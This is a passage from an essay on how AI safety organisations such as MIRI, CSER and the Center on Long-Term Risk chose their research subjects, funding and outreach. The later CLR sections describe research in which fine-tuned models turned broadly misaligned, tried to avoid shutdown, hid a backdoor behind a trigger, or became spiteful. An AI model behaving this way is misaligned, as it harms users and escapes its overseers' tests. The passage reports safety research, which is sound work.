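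The objection about convergence also has little force when AI was the reason for choosing the subject. Steven Byrnes studies human social instincts because he expects dangerous AI to learn as the brain does. Even if he is wrong, his work has only one aim, so no separate aims have converged on it. A manager can find out which case applies by asking how the work changed when AI became its purpose. Lewis noticed that supporters of animal charities who came to care mostly about the far future usually kept recommending the same charities, although their new aim should have favoured different projects. Similarly, someone who studied malevolence for the sake of AI would begin with the heads of AI companies and the officials who control military systems, and would give low priority to persuading sperm banks to screen donors, which the essay also suggests. An AI safety organisation that adopted all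 the essay's proposals unchanged would have reason to doubt that it had chosen them for the sake of AI.

Defenders of broad work have a better reply when direct estimates are very poor. Lewis allows that a rough proxy can then be a better guide than trying to calculate the effect. If nobody can tell which AI policy will help in 2040, supporting honest and competent government may be a reasonable substitute. But its supporters then have to explain why honest government is a better proxy than peace, education or economic growth, and Lewis found that people seldom do this and tend to pick whichever proxy they were already working on.

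A researcher's particular skills are another legitimate explanation. A historian who says "history is the most useful thing that *I* can do for AI safety" is making a modest claim about their comparative advantage. That claim can justify keeping the historian but not hiring a second one.

Technical researchers deserve the same scrutiny. A logician might enjoy puzzles about self-reference, then hear of AI risk and conclude that these puzzles are the key to safe AI. That logician is in Oliver's position, and so is an engineer who decides that the safest thing to do is to train large language models, which is also interesting, well paid and good for a career. One reader of Lewis's essay suggested that his list of suspicious claims should include the idea that building enormous language models is the best way both to make AI more capable and to make it safe.

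Direct technical work has one advantage, which is that it studies the thing the organisation worries about. But AI is a broad subject too, and a project about AI isn't necessarily the best one for safety. Lewis's question about what changed applies to engineers as well as political scientists. If an engineer's experiments would look the same at a company with no interest in safety, the organisation should ask what safety benefit it is paying for.

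An organisation also cannot tell whether its staff are biased towards their own subjects by counting how many work on what they studied at university. If ten out of twelve do, that might reflect bias or sensible hiring. It learns more from people who cared about AI risk first and chose a subject afterwards. If they rarely choose a particular subject, such as the psychology of dictators or mathematical logic, the organisation should give less weight to the enthusiasm of people who already loved that subject.

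## What the choice of research does for reputation, recruitment and feedback

An organisation's choice of research affects who applies to work there, which outsiders take it seriously and how soon it discovers its mistakes. These side effects were a large part of why MIRI decided in 2013 to concentrate on mathematics. Enough time has passed to compare that decision with what happened afterwards.

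### MIRI's changes of direction

MIRI began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. By about 2003 he had concluded this was wrong, and MIRI turned to the problem of making such AI safe.

Until 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did research, trained people in rational thinking and ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists for every year from 2006. After handing the training and the conference to other organisations, MIRI spent dozens of hours planning in early 2013 and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. MIRI (2013) then announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", meaning AI that keeps humane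 values while it improves itself.

One of the mathematical problems is the "Löbian obstacle". An AI that rewrites itself would ideally prove that the new version's proofs can be trusted. But Löb's theorem implies that no consistent formal system that includes arithmetic can prove, in general, that whatever it proves is true. MIRI preferred problems like this to philosophical ones, such as how to work out what people would value after reflection, because nobody could yet state the philosophical problems precisely. It hoped to turn them into mathematics eventually, as Claude Shannon had done with information.

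MIRI was choosing mainly between direct technical work, AI strategy research and outreach. Its reasons are also relevant to subjects such as history or psychology, because they concern what research an organisation can hire for, check and explain to outsiders. The table is based on MIRI's later account of its history.

| Period | Main activity | Why MIRI moved on |
|---|---|---|
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning | Others were doing this well, and theory looked more neglected |
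| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of reasoning and decisions | New views about how AI would develop, and enough money to try more approaches |
| 2017–2020 | An engineering-heavy search for new foundations for AI that people could align | Too little progress |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for better plans and writing down its views | Less hope of a technical solution, and more public interest than expected |
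| Since 2023 | Policy and public communication | |

The programme MIRI started in 2017 failed in 2020. Agent foundations research continued alongside it on a smaller scale, so the failure is not evidence against the mathematical work of 2013.

### Whether mathematicians were easier to hire

In 2013 MIRI found good strategy research hard to buy. Few people had the knowledge and analytical ability to contribute, and newcomers struggled to catch up because researchers had not clearly written up most of their findings. Mathematics research looked cheaper. The four-person workshop of November 2012 had produced a new logic for reasoning about probabilities, and MIRI expected further workshops to cost about $5,000 each. It planned to use these workshops to learn how to produce mathematics research efficiently before hiring anyone.

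MIRI's other work in 2013 supports the complaint about strategy. Its strategic and explanatory output included eight papers, four book chapters, 23 analytical blog posts and 16 interviews with experts. Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, wrote in its review of the year that research meant to teach MIRI something new had usually changed its views only slightly. He thought it might take ten doctoral theses' worth of work to get a 2:1 update (from 50% to 67%, for example) on one important strategic question. At four years per thesis, a team of twelve would need more than three years.

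Interviews were much more useful to MIRI than in-depth blog posts for the staff time they took. Each interview took a few hours, compared with 10 to 60 for a post, and many put MIRI in contact with useful specialists. An organisation that wants to know what historians or psychologists think can interview some before it employs one.

Good mathematicians turned out to be scarce too, so the difficulty of hiring strategists was a weaker reason to choose mathematics. MIRI (2017) had added fewer people than it had budgeted for because more research staff had left than usual. It planned to hire about ten more in two years, mostly software engineers, and expected this to be easier than before because it no longer needed only "pure researchers who can work with a high degree of independence". By 2025 agent foundations was one of the smallest fields in AI safety and governance one of the largest.

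The shortage of strategists in 2013 did not last, probably in part because people wrote down the missing analysis, as MIRI had expected Nick Bostrom to do in *Superintelligence*. Muehlhauser had also noticed that graduate students, unlike professors, were asking MIRI for questions to work on, and he planned to publish descriptions of suitable projects. An organisation that can't find researchers in a young subject may do better to publish its open questions than to avoid the subject.

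### Who had the advantage in theory and outreach

MIRI also believed that it had a comparative advantage in theory. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical side of Friendly AI, and MIRI's workshops were making it a meeting place for others. It saw itself at a disadvantage in outreach. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge were doing more to interest the public, and MIRI could not match the prestige of their universities.

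Some evidence suggests that the advantage in theoretical research was real. During the 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee called the agent foundations programme "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. An employee is not a neutral judge, but Riedel and Deibel, who counted citations to technical AI safety work from 2016 to 2020, ranked MIRI third.

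By 2025 the judgement about outreach was out of date. That year Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to MIRI (2025), the book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with the authors drew millions of views. By then MIRI had about seven people working on communication and a second team working on governance, and it supported only a small amount of technical alignment research. It still had no university backing, but the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from eminent AI researchers had made people much more willing to listen.

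Lisa Thiergart, then on MIRI's staff, disagreed with the turn to policy and communication. Thiergart argued in a note to MIRI's announcement that research remained the organisation's greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term, and that government advisers and decision-makers in AI companies needed technical arguments about the risk, preferably backed by experiments, more than the public needed philosophical ones. MIRI's governance team now does some technical work of this kind, such as studying how governments could verify what AI chips are being used for.

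In both periods MIRI's advantage depended heavily on Yudkowsky, who kept it when he moved from mathematics to writing a bestseller. That was a good reason to build a programme around him, but it did little to show which subject the next employee should study.

### What mathematicians could and could not check

A mathematician can start work on a clearly stated problem without first accepting that AI is dangerous. Strategy papers usually combine several disciplines and rely on assumptions that many academics reject, for example about how hard it is to specify human values. When MIRI posted a draft of its first result online, several professional mathematicians commented within hours, including the Fields Medalist Timothy Gowers. Muehlhauser expected the prestige of technical work to help with recruitment and outreach too.

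He was right that mathematicians would engage, but they could answer only one of the questions MIRI needed to ask. Gowers could tell whether a proof was correct, but he was in no special position to say whether the theorem would make AI safer, and most of the doubt was about that. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, publicly expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research but still gave it large grants. *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work* quotes one argument for such support, which is that MIRI relied on a combination of assumptions no other group was exploring, so its work was useful as part of a wider portfolio even if it was controversial.

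After 2017 MIRI kept most of its new research secret for fear of speeding up the development of dangerous AI, and so gave up much of the benefit of publishing. Outside mathematicians couldn't correct or extend its secret results, and possible recruits couldn't judge what they would be joining. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Some observers pointed out that an organisation might also publish nothing because it had nothing worth publishing.

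The danger may have justified MIRI's secrecy, but the secrecy meant that one of the main reasons for choosing mathematics no longer applied to most of MIRI's work. Research on the history of technology or the psychology of tyrants seldom needs such secrecy, so it is easier to show to outsiders than some technical work, even if fewer of them find it impressive.

### From technical work to strategy

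Muehlhauser's less obvious argument for technical research was that it might be the best way to get strategists. Hard technical problems attract exceptionally able young people, some of whom later become interested in the larger questions. He gave the example of Paul Christiano, who had won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and co-written a paper on quantum money before turning 20. Christiano first became interested because he liked the puzzle of how to confine an AI using cryptography. He then spent more than 200 hours talking to Carl Shulman, a researcher at MIRI, and became, in Muehlhauser's view, one of the most useful strategists in the field.

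Christiano's later career supports this assessment. He founded the Alignment Research Center, and *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes him as head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Soares followed a similar path within MIRI. He co-wrote its mathematical agenda in 2014, and by 2025 he was its president, had co-written its bestseller and had met policymakers on its behalf.

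Christiano, however, had become a strategist before Muehlhauser wrote about him in 2013, so he isn't evidence that that year's decision worked. We also can't infer much about the success rate from two successes. Estimating it would require counting the mathematicians who never took up strategy and guessing how many of the others would have done so anyway, so MIRI's record is inconclusive.

The example does show that the change took two hundred hours, or five full working weeks, from Shulman, who was one of the few people MIRI considered able to do strategy research. If MIRI had replaced all its strategists with mathematicians, Christiano would have had nobody there to talk to. Similarly, an organisation that hires a historian or a psychologist in the hope that they will later contribute to AI policy should budget for a colleague to teach them about AI.

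### Learning by trying

Some strategic questions may have no answer until somebody attempts the technical problem. Muehlhauser's examples included how much harder safe AI is than AI in general, whether many people can work on it in parallel, how much of the research they can safely publish, and whether developers can add safety to any AI system or have to design for it from the beginning. He compared MIRI to a start-up, whose founders should think about strategy for a while and then try to build something.

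This reason has the best support in MIRI's later history, because MIRI repeatedly changed its plans in response to what its staff learned from technical work. By 2017 they believed that most kinds of advanced AI could not be made safe after they were built without delays of several years, and they concluded that developers would have to choose designs they could understand from the inside. In 2020 Soares reported that the search for such designs had "largely failed". MIRI then turned to policy, both because it had less hope that anybody would find a technical solution in time and because the public had responded unexpectedly well to its warnings.

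It is harder to say how much MIRI should have concluded from the failure, because Soares didn't know whether it was due to poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. If it was poor execution, the failure is weak evidence about what another team could achieve.

Suppose an ambitious project would fail 95% of the time if alignment were extremely hard and 80% of the time if it were only moderately hard. Someone who considered the two equally likely should raise their probability of "extremely hard" from 50% to about 54% after seeing the project fail. It would take four independent failures of this kind to produce the 2:1 update that Muehlhauser thought might require ten doctoral theses. A success would have been much more informative, raising the probability of "moderately hard" from 50% to 80%.

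Other safety researchers had much the same public evidence and mostly continued with technical work. They could reasonably doubt that MIRI's approach had been a fair test of theirs, since MIRI deliberately avoided the kind of machine learning that produced today's models. Both sides learned about their own methods by trying them, but they still disagreed about the problem as a whole.

How long it takes to learn that research is failing also matters for a small organisation. MIRI described its progress as steady but disappointing in 2019 and changed course about a year later, roughly three years after the research push began. The employee who praised agent foundations thought this later push had been the right bet despite producing essentially nothing. The employee added that MIRI's smaller and clearer projects had worked out more often than its larger or vaguer ones, an observation managers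 can use in any subject.

Outreach gives quick feedback of a different kind. MIRI can count book sales and interviews within weeks, but it says its aim is an adequate global response to the danger rather than media coverage. In late 2025 it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication worked. Sales figures and mathematical proofs are both easy to check, but neither shows whether the risk has fallen.

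### What donors did when the research changed

MIRI's standing with donors improved during its move to research, and Timelines Wiki credits Muehlhauser with turning the organisation round. But in those years MIRI also became more professional, changed its name and improved its relations with effective altruists and AI researchers, so nobody can say how much its mathematical research contributed.

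MIRI's 2015 summer fundraiser brought in $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any of its earlier fundraisers. MIRI's spending rose from $1.73 million in 2016 to a peak of $7.7 million in 2020. By December 2020, when MIRI announced that its main programme had failed, Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million that year, more than twice as much as all other donors combined.

When MIRI next asked the public for money, in December 2025, it didn't know how many past donors would pay for communication and governance. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a matching grant brought the total to $3.4 million, or 57% of the $6 million target. Of these donors, 195 were new, and the 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the donated money.

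Many donors evidently supported MIRI's goal or its people rather than one method of research. The figures don't show how many earlier donors stopped giving because of the change. They also come from a period when far more people were worried about AI, which probably helped MIRI raise money whatever it studied.

Soon afterwards Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Moskovitz's gift was more than five times what the 350 donors had given between them. One wealthy supporter can matter more to an organisation's budget than its reputation with hundreds of others. Such a supporter can protect unusual research, but can also make the choice of research depend on what one person finds convincing.

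MIRI could redirect its money more easily than its staff. Some researchers left in 2020 because MIRI was abandoning the work that suited them. When it turned to policy, a supporter asked whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do work that needed quite different skills. At the end of 2024, MIRI reported that it was still hiring and training people for its new teams.

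### A university centre with many subjects

MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced StopWatch, a commentary on AI news that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes that people who come for the other subjects will be more willing to hear about the long-term risks. Some university centres have made a similar case for research that has little to do with AI.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge studies biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. A report to its management board (CSER, 2019) covered about five months. During that time, CSER researchers advised a UN panel on AI and helped run a workshop with over 20 AI safety papers. They also published philosophy papers on luck and equality, supported an art exhibition and put the centre's name on a report about business school rankings. The chair of the board, the economist Partha Dasgupta,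 was going to lead a British government review of the economics of biodiversity.

When CSER posted the report online, a reader asked what biodiversity had to do with existential risk. A staff member replied that sudden ecosystem changes could contribute to it by disrupting food and water supplies. The reader was unconvinced, arguing that people had made only about 1% of species extinct and that the damage was mostly to local ecosystems, so other regions could learn from it. A paper that CSER had cited in support cast doubt on the connection.

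Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's co-director, conceded much of this. He leaned towards the sceptical paper himself, and did not think that careers advisers should recommend biodiversity as a top priority. It was a small part of CSER's work, and Dasgupta did not depend on the centre's grants. His defence was mostly about side effects:

- Governments would see that people connected with existential risk, a subject that had recently seemed "flaky", did reliable work on problems they already cared about.
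- CSER's researchers would learn how policy is made and get to know the people who make it.
- Academics have to remain credible in their own disciplines, and some of their funding can't be spent on existential risk.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also thought that the field needed some "purists" and that there would be moments to press governments hard about a single risk. He believed these few large opportunities would depend on many smaller efforts beforehand. His critic replied that politicians have limited attention for existential risk, so Dasgupta's influence made things worse because it could distract them from more serious dangers. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that the government had already decided to study biodiversity, so Dasgupta was not taking time it would otherwise have given to AI.

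That answer is convincing for the biodiversity review, but it doesn't show that the review helped AI safety. CSER also had some success addressing AI directly. The UN panel highlighted five of more than 150 submissions, including the advice from CSER and its Oxford colleagues. The centre's general reputation may have helped, but we can't separate its effect from that of addressing AI directly.

A new organisation now has less reason than CSER had in 2019 to study other subjects in order to be heard on AI. By 2025, MIRI's chief executive had taken part in a US Senate forum and testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons. One of its researchers had also spoken to a scientific advisory board at the UN, although MIRI had neither a university affiliation nor a record of research on more familiar risks. Studying other subjects may still help organisations be heard on concerns that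 most officials find as strange as AI risk once seemed, such as s-risks.

### Credit by association

Another reader said that CSER hadn't failed to set priorities and might have good reasons for its indirect projects, but complained that outsiders couldn't tell what those reasons were. When an organisation reports indirect projects alongside work on extinction, people may assume that all of them are equally valuable, which the reader called the "good-by-association fallacy". A wide range of projects might bring existential risk into the mainstream sooner, but the term could also lose its meaning as others adopted it for their own purposes.

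For example, the listed report on business school rankings made it look as though a centre for studying human extinction had spent its money on comparing business schools. Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that Ellen Quigley had done most of the work in 2018 for a project at Cambridge's business school, before she joined CSER's paid staff. CSER added its name because the report was good and offered useful contacts, and it gave follow-up work a lower priority than other projects. Four days after publication, the *Financial Times* announced a complete review of how it ranked business schools.

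With this information, the project looks like an opportunity that took few resources rather than a strange priority. A sentence next to each project could have given its purpose, who funded it and roughly how much staff time it took. These statements are most useful if the organisation writes them before the project begins, because almost any project produces some useful contacts that could be used to justify it afterwards. Reviewers can then check whether the expected benefits appeared.

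Ó hÉigeartaigh said that any such centre would mix direct and indirect work. The reader agreed, but pointed out that this doesn't make every existing mixture a good one. If half of a centre's projects are indirect, it still has to explain why a quarter would not have won the same contacts and credibility.

### How reviewers counted mixed output

Donors without time to read everything often relied on Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer who published a long survey of AI safety organisations every year from 2016 to 2021. Larks compared what each organisation had produced with its budget, and its reserves with its planned spending. The surveys concentrated on AI. In 2020 Larks had not read the Future of Humanity Institute's papers on biological risks, but wrote that they were surely "very good and important". Larks treated CSER's non-AI work similarly.

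This method can make a mixed organisation look inefficient. Suppose it spends $1 million a year, half of it on AI, and produces ten good AI papers. A reviewer who divides the whole budget by the number of AI papers gets $100,000 per paper, although each actually cost $50,000. Larks warned readers who cared about other causes that their priorities might differ, especially for organisations like these. But a donor who looked only at the AI papers and the total budget could easily miss that some of the money paid for other research.

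An organisation that mixes AI and other research can get too much credit from casual readers and too little from careful ones. Publishing separate spending figures for each subject would help with both problems. It would also help if the organisation's research on history or ethics is supposed to serve its AI work, since a reviewer could ask whether its AI researchers had used the results.

Secrecy, like breadth, made organisations hard to review. Larks admired MIRI's theoretical work partly because companies had little reason of their own to do it, but found the secret part very difficult to evaluate. During the 2025 fundraiser, a donor still wanted to know which of MIRI's past projects had succeeded, how it could tell, and what they had cost. A MIRI employee answered that MIRI suited donors who would pay for varied experiments, many of which would fail, and that people who wanted a known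 product should give it less. The answer was honest about which donors MIRI suited, but it left everyone else to judge the organisation by its reputation.

### The distance from universities

The most recent criticism concerns the whole field. An article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that AI safety researchers have built a separate world with its own training programmes, funders and websites, and so escape some of the scrutiny that academics face. Many of them live and work close together in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. The article gives the example of new interpretability researchers who "reinvent" methods that specialists in language processing already had.

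It also describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly works against its developers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language. The ape-language researchers tended to see language in ambiguous behaviour, and people who already expect AI to scheme could make the same mistake. This warning about method comes from the history of another subject, and it holds whether or not apes resemble language models.

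The separation also has advantages. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety group Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. At the rates used earlier for the arrival of transformative AI, a three-month delay would reduce a result's value by about 5% if h is 0.2 and 16% if h is 0.7. Posting the paper online first avoids nearly all of this loss, because other researchers can use it while it is under review, but writing it still takes time. Reviewers are also often overworked, and some have ChatGPT do the review.

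The AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places. Speed was one reason, but some said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, and others said that they didn't know how to write such papers. Not publishing there is a serious weakness for an organisation that hopes to recruit, because people it hasn't met can't easily find its work. This should matter less now that students are keen to enter the field. Applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years.

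Research on other subjects doesn't necessarily bring a safety organisation closer to the academics whose criticism it needs most. Hiring a historian can improve its contacts with historians, but machine learning specialists are better placed to judge whether an experiment on a language model is new or sound. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which had done a lot of philosophy, later wanted work that people outside its own circle would recognise.

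Joining a university is a more drastic remedy, and it can restrict what an organisation does. In 2021 Oxford University apparently would not let the Future of Humanity Institute raise money. The Centre for the Governance of AI left the institute that year, partly for more independence, and accepted that it might lose some prestige. A small organisation can get some of the scrutiny without such restrictions by paying outside specialists to review its work and submitting its most important papers to ordinary conferences.

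## How the Center on Long-Term Risk moved from ethics to language models

The oldest of the 144 publications listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is a 2009 essay on wild animal suffering. One of the newest is a research agenda on preventing AI systems from having the goal of causing suffering. CLR changed its main subject several times in between and usually published its reasons, so its record can help show whether early research on ethics and other subjects contributed to its later work on AI.

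### What CLR published

The table counts CLR's outputs by its own labels. "Multi-agent systems" includes work on bargaining between AI systems, and "language models" includes everything CLR files under "Model Personas" or "Preventing Malevolent AI".

| Period | All | Ethics | Priorities | Decision theory | AI forecasting | Multi-agent systems | Language models | Other or no label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
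| 2009–15 | 27 | 13 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2016–19 | 46 | 10 | 14 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 2020–22 | 32 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| 2023–24 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2025–26 | 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 17 | 2 |

In the first period, 23 of the 27 outputs were about ethics or priorities, while in the last, 23 of 27 were about language models or multi-agent systems. Only one of the 24 ethics outputs came after 2018.

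CLR wrote about AI from early on. A 2013 essay discusses how international hostility could feed an AI arms race, and a 2014 essay filed under ethics considers whether AI systems that learn from reward and punishment might be sentient. The larger change was in method, as CLR moved from arguing about AI to running experiments on it.

These counts are rough. The published plans and budgets of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) go back only to 2013, so the essays of 2009 and 2011 are older than the organisation. There are also 23 outputs with no label, but judging by their descriptions, only one is about ethics, specifically how much morality can demand of people. CLR also added labels later, so two posts from 2018 now carry the label "Safe Pareto Improvements", a term that researchers adopted afterwards. The list is incomplete too. In its *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, CLR reported four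 essays from a series on moral anti-realism, which denies that moral facts exist independently of anyone's views, but the list includes only an earlier essay from that series.

Outputs are also a poor measure of researchers' time. A blog post counts as much as a paper in *Nature*, and unpublished work doesn't count at all. One 2026 paper on the list has eight authors, and researchers at another organisation, Truthful AI, led the work.

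### From moral advocacy to conflict between AI systems

According to its *Transparency* page, CLR began as a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation, a Swiss charity. The foundation had worked on global health, farm animals and wild animals before it turned to s-risks from AI. In 2015 its researchers rated open questions in ethics by priority. They gave seven out of ten to the question of whether adding people with bad lives makes the world worse while adding people with good lives doesn't make it better. They gave five to what suffering is, including whether fundamental physics contains any.

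Until 2018, people who worked on extinction risks had little contact with the foundation, even though many shared its philosophical views. The foundation asked them for feedback and, in response, decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. Its research on ethics declined at about the same time as its advocacy, with five ethics outputs on the list from 2017, one from 2018 and none from 2019. In its review of 2019, the foundation reported a grant of $1 million over two years from Open Philanthropy.

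The change was hard on the staff. Managers later admitted they had not foreseen how much it would alter everyone's daily work. The foundation also published less in 2019 than it intended, although it was satisfied with its internal drafts.

The foundation focused its 2020 agenda on conflict involving advanced AI because it considered s-risks from conflict among the most important, tractable and neglected. It was especially worried that a powerful AI might threaten to cause suffering to extract concessions from people who want to prevent that suffering, much as the nuclear powers threatened each other during the Cold War.

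The agenda left out nine groups of topics that the foundation still considered very important, including malevolence, rights for digital minds, genetic enhancement and population ethics. Researchers could choose topics from these groups or from the agenda, and the foundation expected its publications to depend largely on the researchers' ideas and motivation.

CLR, as the organisation was now called, kept this mixture for 2021. Conflict was its first priority and malevolence its second, and individual researchers could also explore other areas. CLR argued that entirely new areas might be valuable because research on s-risks was still at an early stage. The forecasting column shows how much such exploration can depend on one person. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote all five forecasting outputs of 2020–22, and the list has none from later years.

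CLR's funding was also unstable. After a shortfall, it cut its original 2023 budget by 30%, and staff took voluntary pay cuts to help make the money last six months. Budgeted UK salaries fell from £1.07 million in *CLR Budget 2022 UK* to £0.72 million in *CLR Budget 2023 UK*, then returned to about £1 million in the middle estimate of *CLR Budget 2024 UK*. The list shows six outputs a year in 2023 and 2024, compared with about eleven a year in 2020–22, though the cuts may not be the reason.

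*CLR Budget 2024* puts total spending at $2.9 million to $3.7 million. Computing accounts for 4–7% of this and employees for more than half. A small organisation can therefore start experimenting on models without changing its budget much, but it needs different staff.

### The turn to experiments

In 2024, CLR published its first agenda for experiments on AI models. Mia Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* proposed identifying traits that would make AI systems more likely to contribute to s-risks, finding ways to measure those traits, and testing current systems for them. It focused mainly on traits that could lead to conflict between AI systems.

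In February 2025, Taylor and Tristan Cook went much further and planned to devote most of the Center on Long-Term Risk's research to language-model experiments that outsiders could easily understand and evaluate. Many promising ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and other safety researchers, so the center wanted expertise and working relationships that would help it influence them. It hoped to be known as a leader in one relevant area by the end of the year.

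CLR called this "capacity-building research". An experiment could be worthwhile on these terms even if it did not directly reduce any s-risk, because it might give CLR more influence later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had defended its biodiversity work in a similar way. CLR's experiments were easier to justify because they were about AI and would teach its staff skills they needed.

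CLR chose *personas* from its three candidate subjects. Personas are groups of traits that tend to appear together in a model's behaviour. In its since-replaced *Model Persona Research Agenda*, CLR explained that nobody can yet study the AI systems it is worried about, and that no single path to catastrophe stands out. It therefore looked for research that would be useful in many scenarios.

### Emergent misalignment

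CLR's best-known experimental result came from Niels Warncke's work there with Jan Betley and colleagues. They found that models trained to write insecure code without telling the user also gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. In some cases up to half of a model's answers were misaligned, although the same model could also behave well.

Further tests helped to show what caused it:

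- Models trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently, so the insecure code had done more than weaken the models' refusals.
- When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment did not appear. The code alone was therefore not enough to cause it.
- When the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only after a particular trigger, it became misaligned only when the trigger was present. A safety test without the trigger would have missed the problem.

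The first paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025, and *Nature* published a fuller version in 2026. The result also led to more experiments at CLR. Taylor and colleagues built a dataset of over a thousand examples of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it as intended. The tasks were harmless, such as writing poems and simple functions. But after GPT-4.1 was trained on them, it wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. Like the experiment on unpopular tastes, this showed that training data can cause misalignment without containing anything obviously harmful.

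CLR researchers then led work on a partial remedy called *inoculation prompting*. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then removes it before anyone uses the model. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers added an instruction saying that the model always speaks Spanish, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. This would also explain the result with the security class.

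Inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment in several settings, but later work found problems:

- Prompts similar to the one used in training can still bring out the unwanted trait.
- Some of the apparent benefit arises because the model ties everything it learned to the training prompt. Varying the wording restores the wanted traits but also brings back some of the unwanted ones.
- *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from outside CLR, showed only modest protection against reward hacking, with high variability and some loss of performance.

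Other researchers quickly took up the work. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and many others had done follow-up studies of emergent misalignment, and that concurrent and later work at Anthropic had found inoculation prompting effective against reward hacking and the misalignment it causes. This is good evidence that CLR had achieved the recognition it wanted, although it shared credit for the main discovery with its collaborators. The discovery owed little to the new plan, since the first paper came out in the same month as the plan.

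Interest from companies also makes the subject less neglected. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study whose team included an Anthropic researcher, compared models' internal activity when they played many different characters with their activity as the usual assistant. It examined whether odd behaviour comes from drifting into another persona. Anthropic has also described personas as an especially important kind of pattern that models learn from text. A large company can run more of these experiments than CLR, so CLR's next general study of personas will probably add less than its first did.

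CLR has been open about how the research could fail. In *A Case for Model Persona Research*, Warncke and two colleagues called it "a bit of a bet" that the first powerful AI systems will resemble today's. A very capable system might have a character unlike any human one, or heavy training on tasks might produce the same tendencies regardless of its persona. They went ahead partly because they knew of nothing else they could test today that was much more likely to apply to future systems. One reader pointed out that training data contains a huge number of personas, so researchers need to know which ones matter.

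### From malevolent people to malevolent AI

CLR's research on malevolence began with the 2020 essay about dictators. That year, its *Priority areas* page, which CLR now describes as outdated, also listed malevolent individuals. CLR was already privately exploring how a preference for creating suffering could arise in AI.

The link between the two subjects is clearest in CLR's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023). It defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Spite makes conflict more likely because a spiteful agent minds the damage less, and spite could persist even if developers failed to give the AI the goals they intended.

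Training could produce spiteful AI agents by accident. Suppose two agents play a game in which one can give up a point to make the other lose three. This move lowers an agent's reward if developers reward it for its own points, but puts it two points further ahead of its rival if they keep whichever agent scores higher. Selecting agents by relative score may therefore favour those that tend to harm others, and developers could avoid this by rewarding absolute scores.

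An appendix draws on research about people. Few humans want to harm others unconditionally, but the desire for revenge is almost universal, and people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. CLR used this research to look for similar failures in AI. For example, agents might learn to threaten a punishment so harsh that nobody ever provokes it. They would then never carry out the threat during training, so they would not learn that it was excessive.

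In 2025 CLR tested one of these ideas by studying whether models trained on zero-sum games became spiteful in other situations. It had not published the results by its annual review. As part of this work, it also studied how the goals a model forms early in training affect its later behaviour. In 2023 CLR had said this question was outside its comparative advantage and that it expected other researchers to answer it. Two years of hiring and experiments had changed what CLR could do, so managers have reason not to treat an organisation's current strengths as permanent.

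Emergent misalignment then made malevolence central to CLR's work. The persona agenda gave more weight to sadism, spite and punitiveness than Taylor's agenda had, and also covered AI systems that might create suffering without any conflict. In its *Summer Update 2026* (2026), CLR announced that it would focus on malevolent personas, and it later published *Preventing Malevolent AI*. One post under the new agenda describes how AI agents that train together might help or hurt one another's attempts at a task, depending on whether they like the behaviour, and so influence what the training reinforces.

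### From surrogate goals to proposals for AI companies

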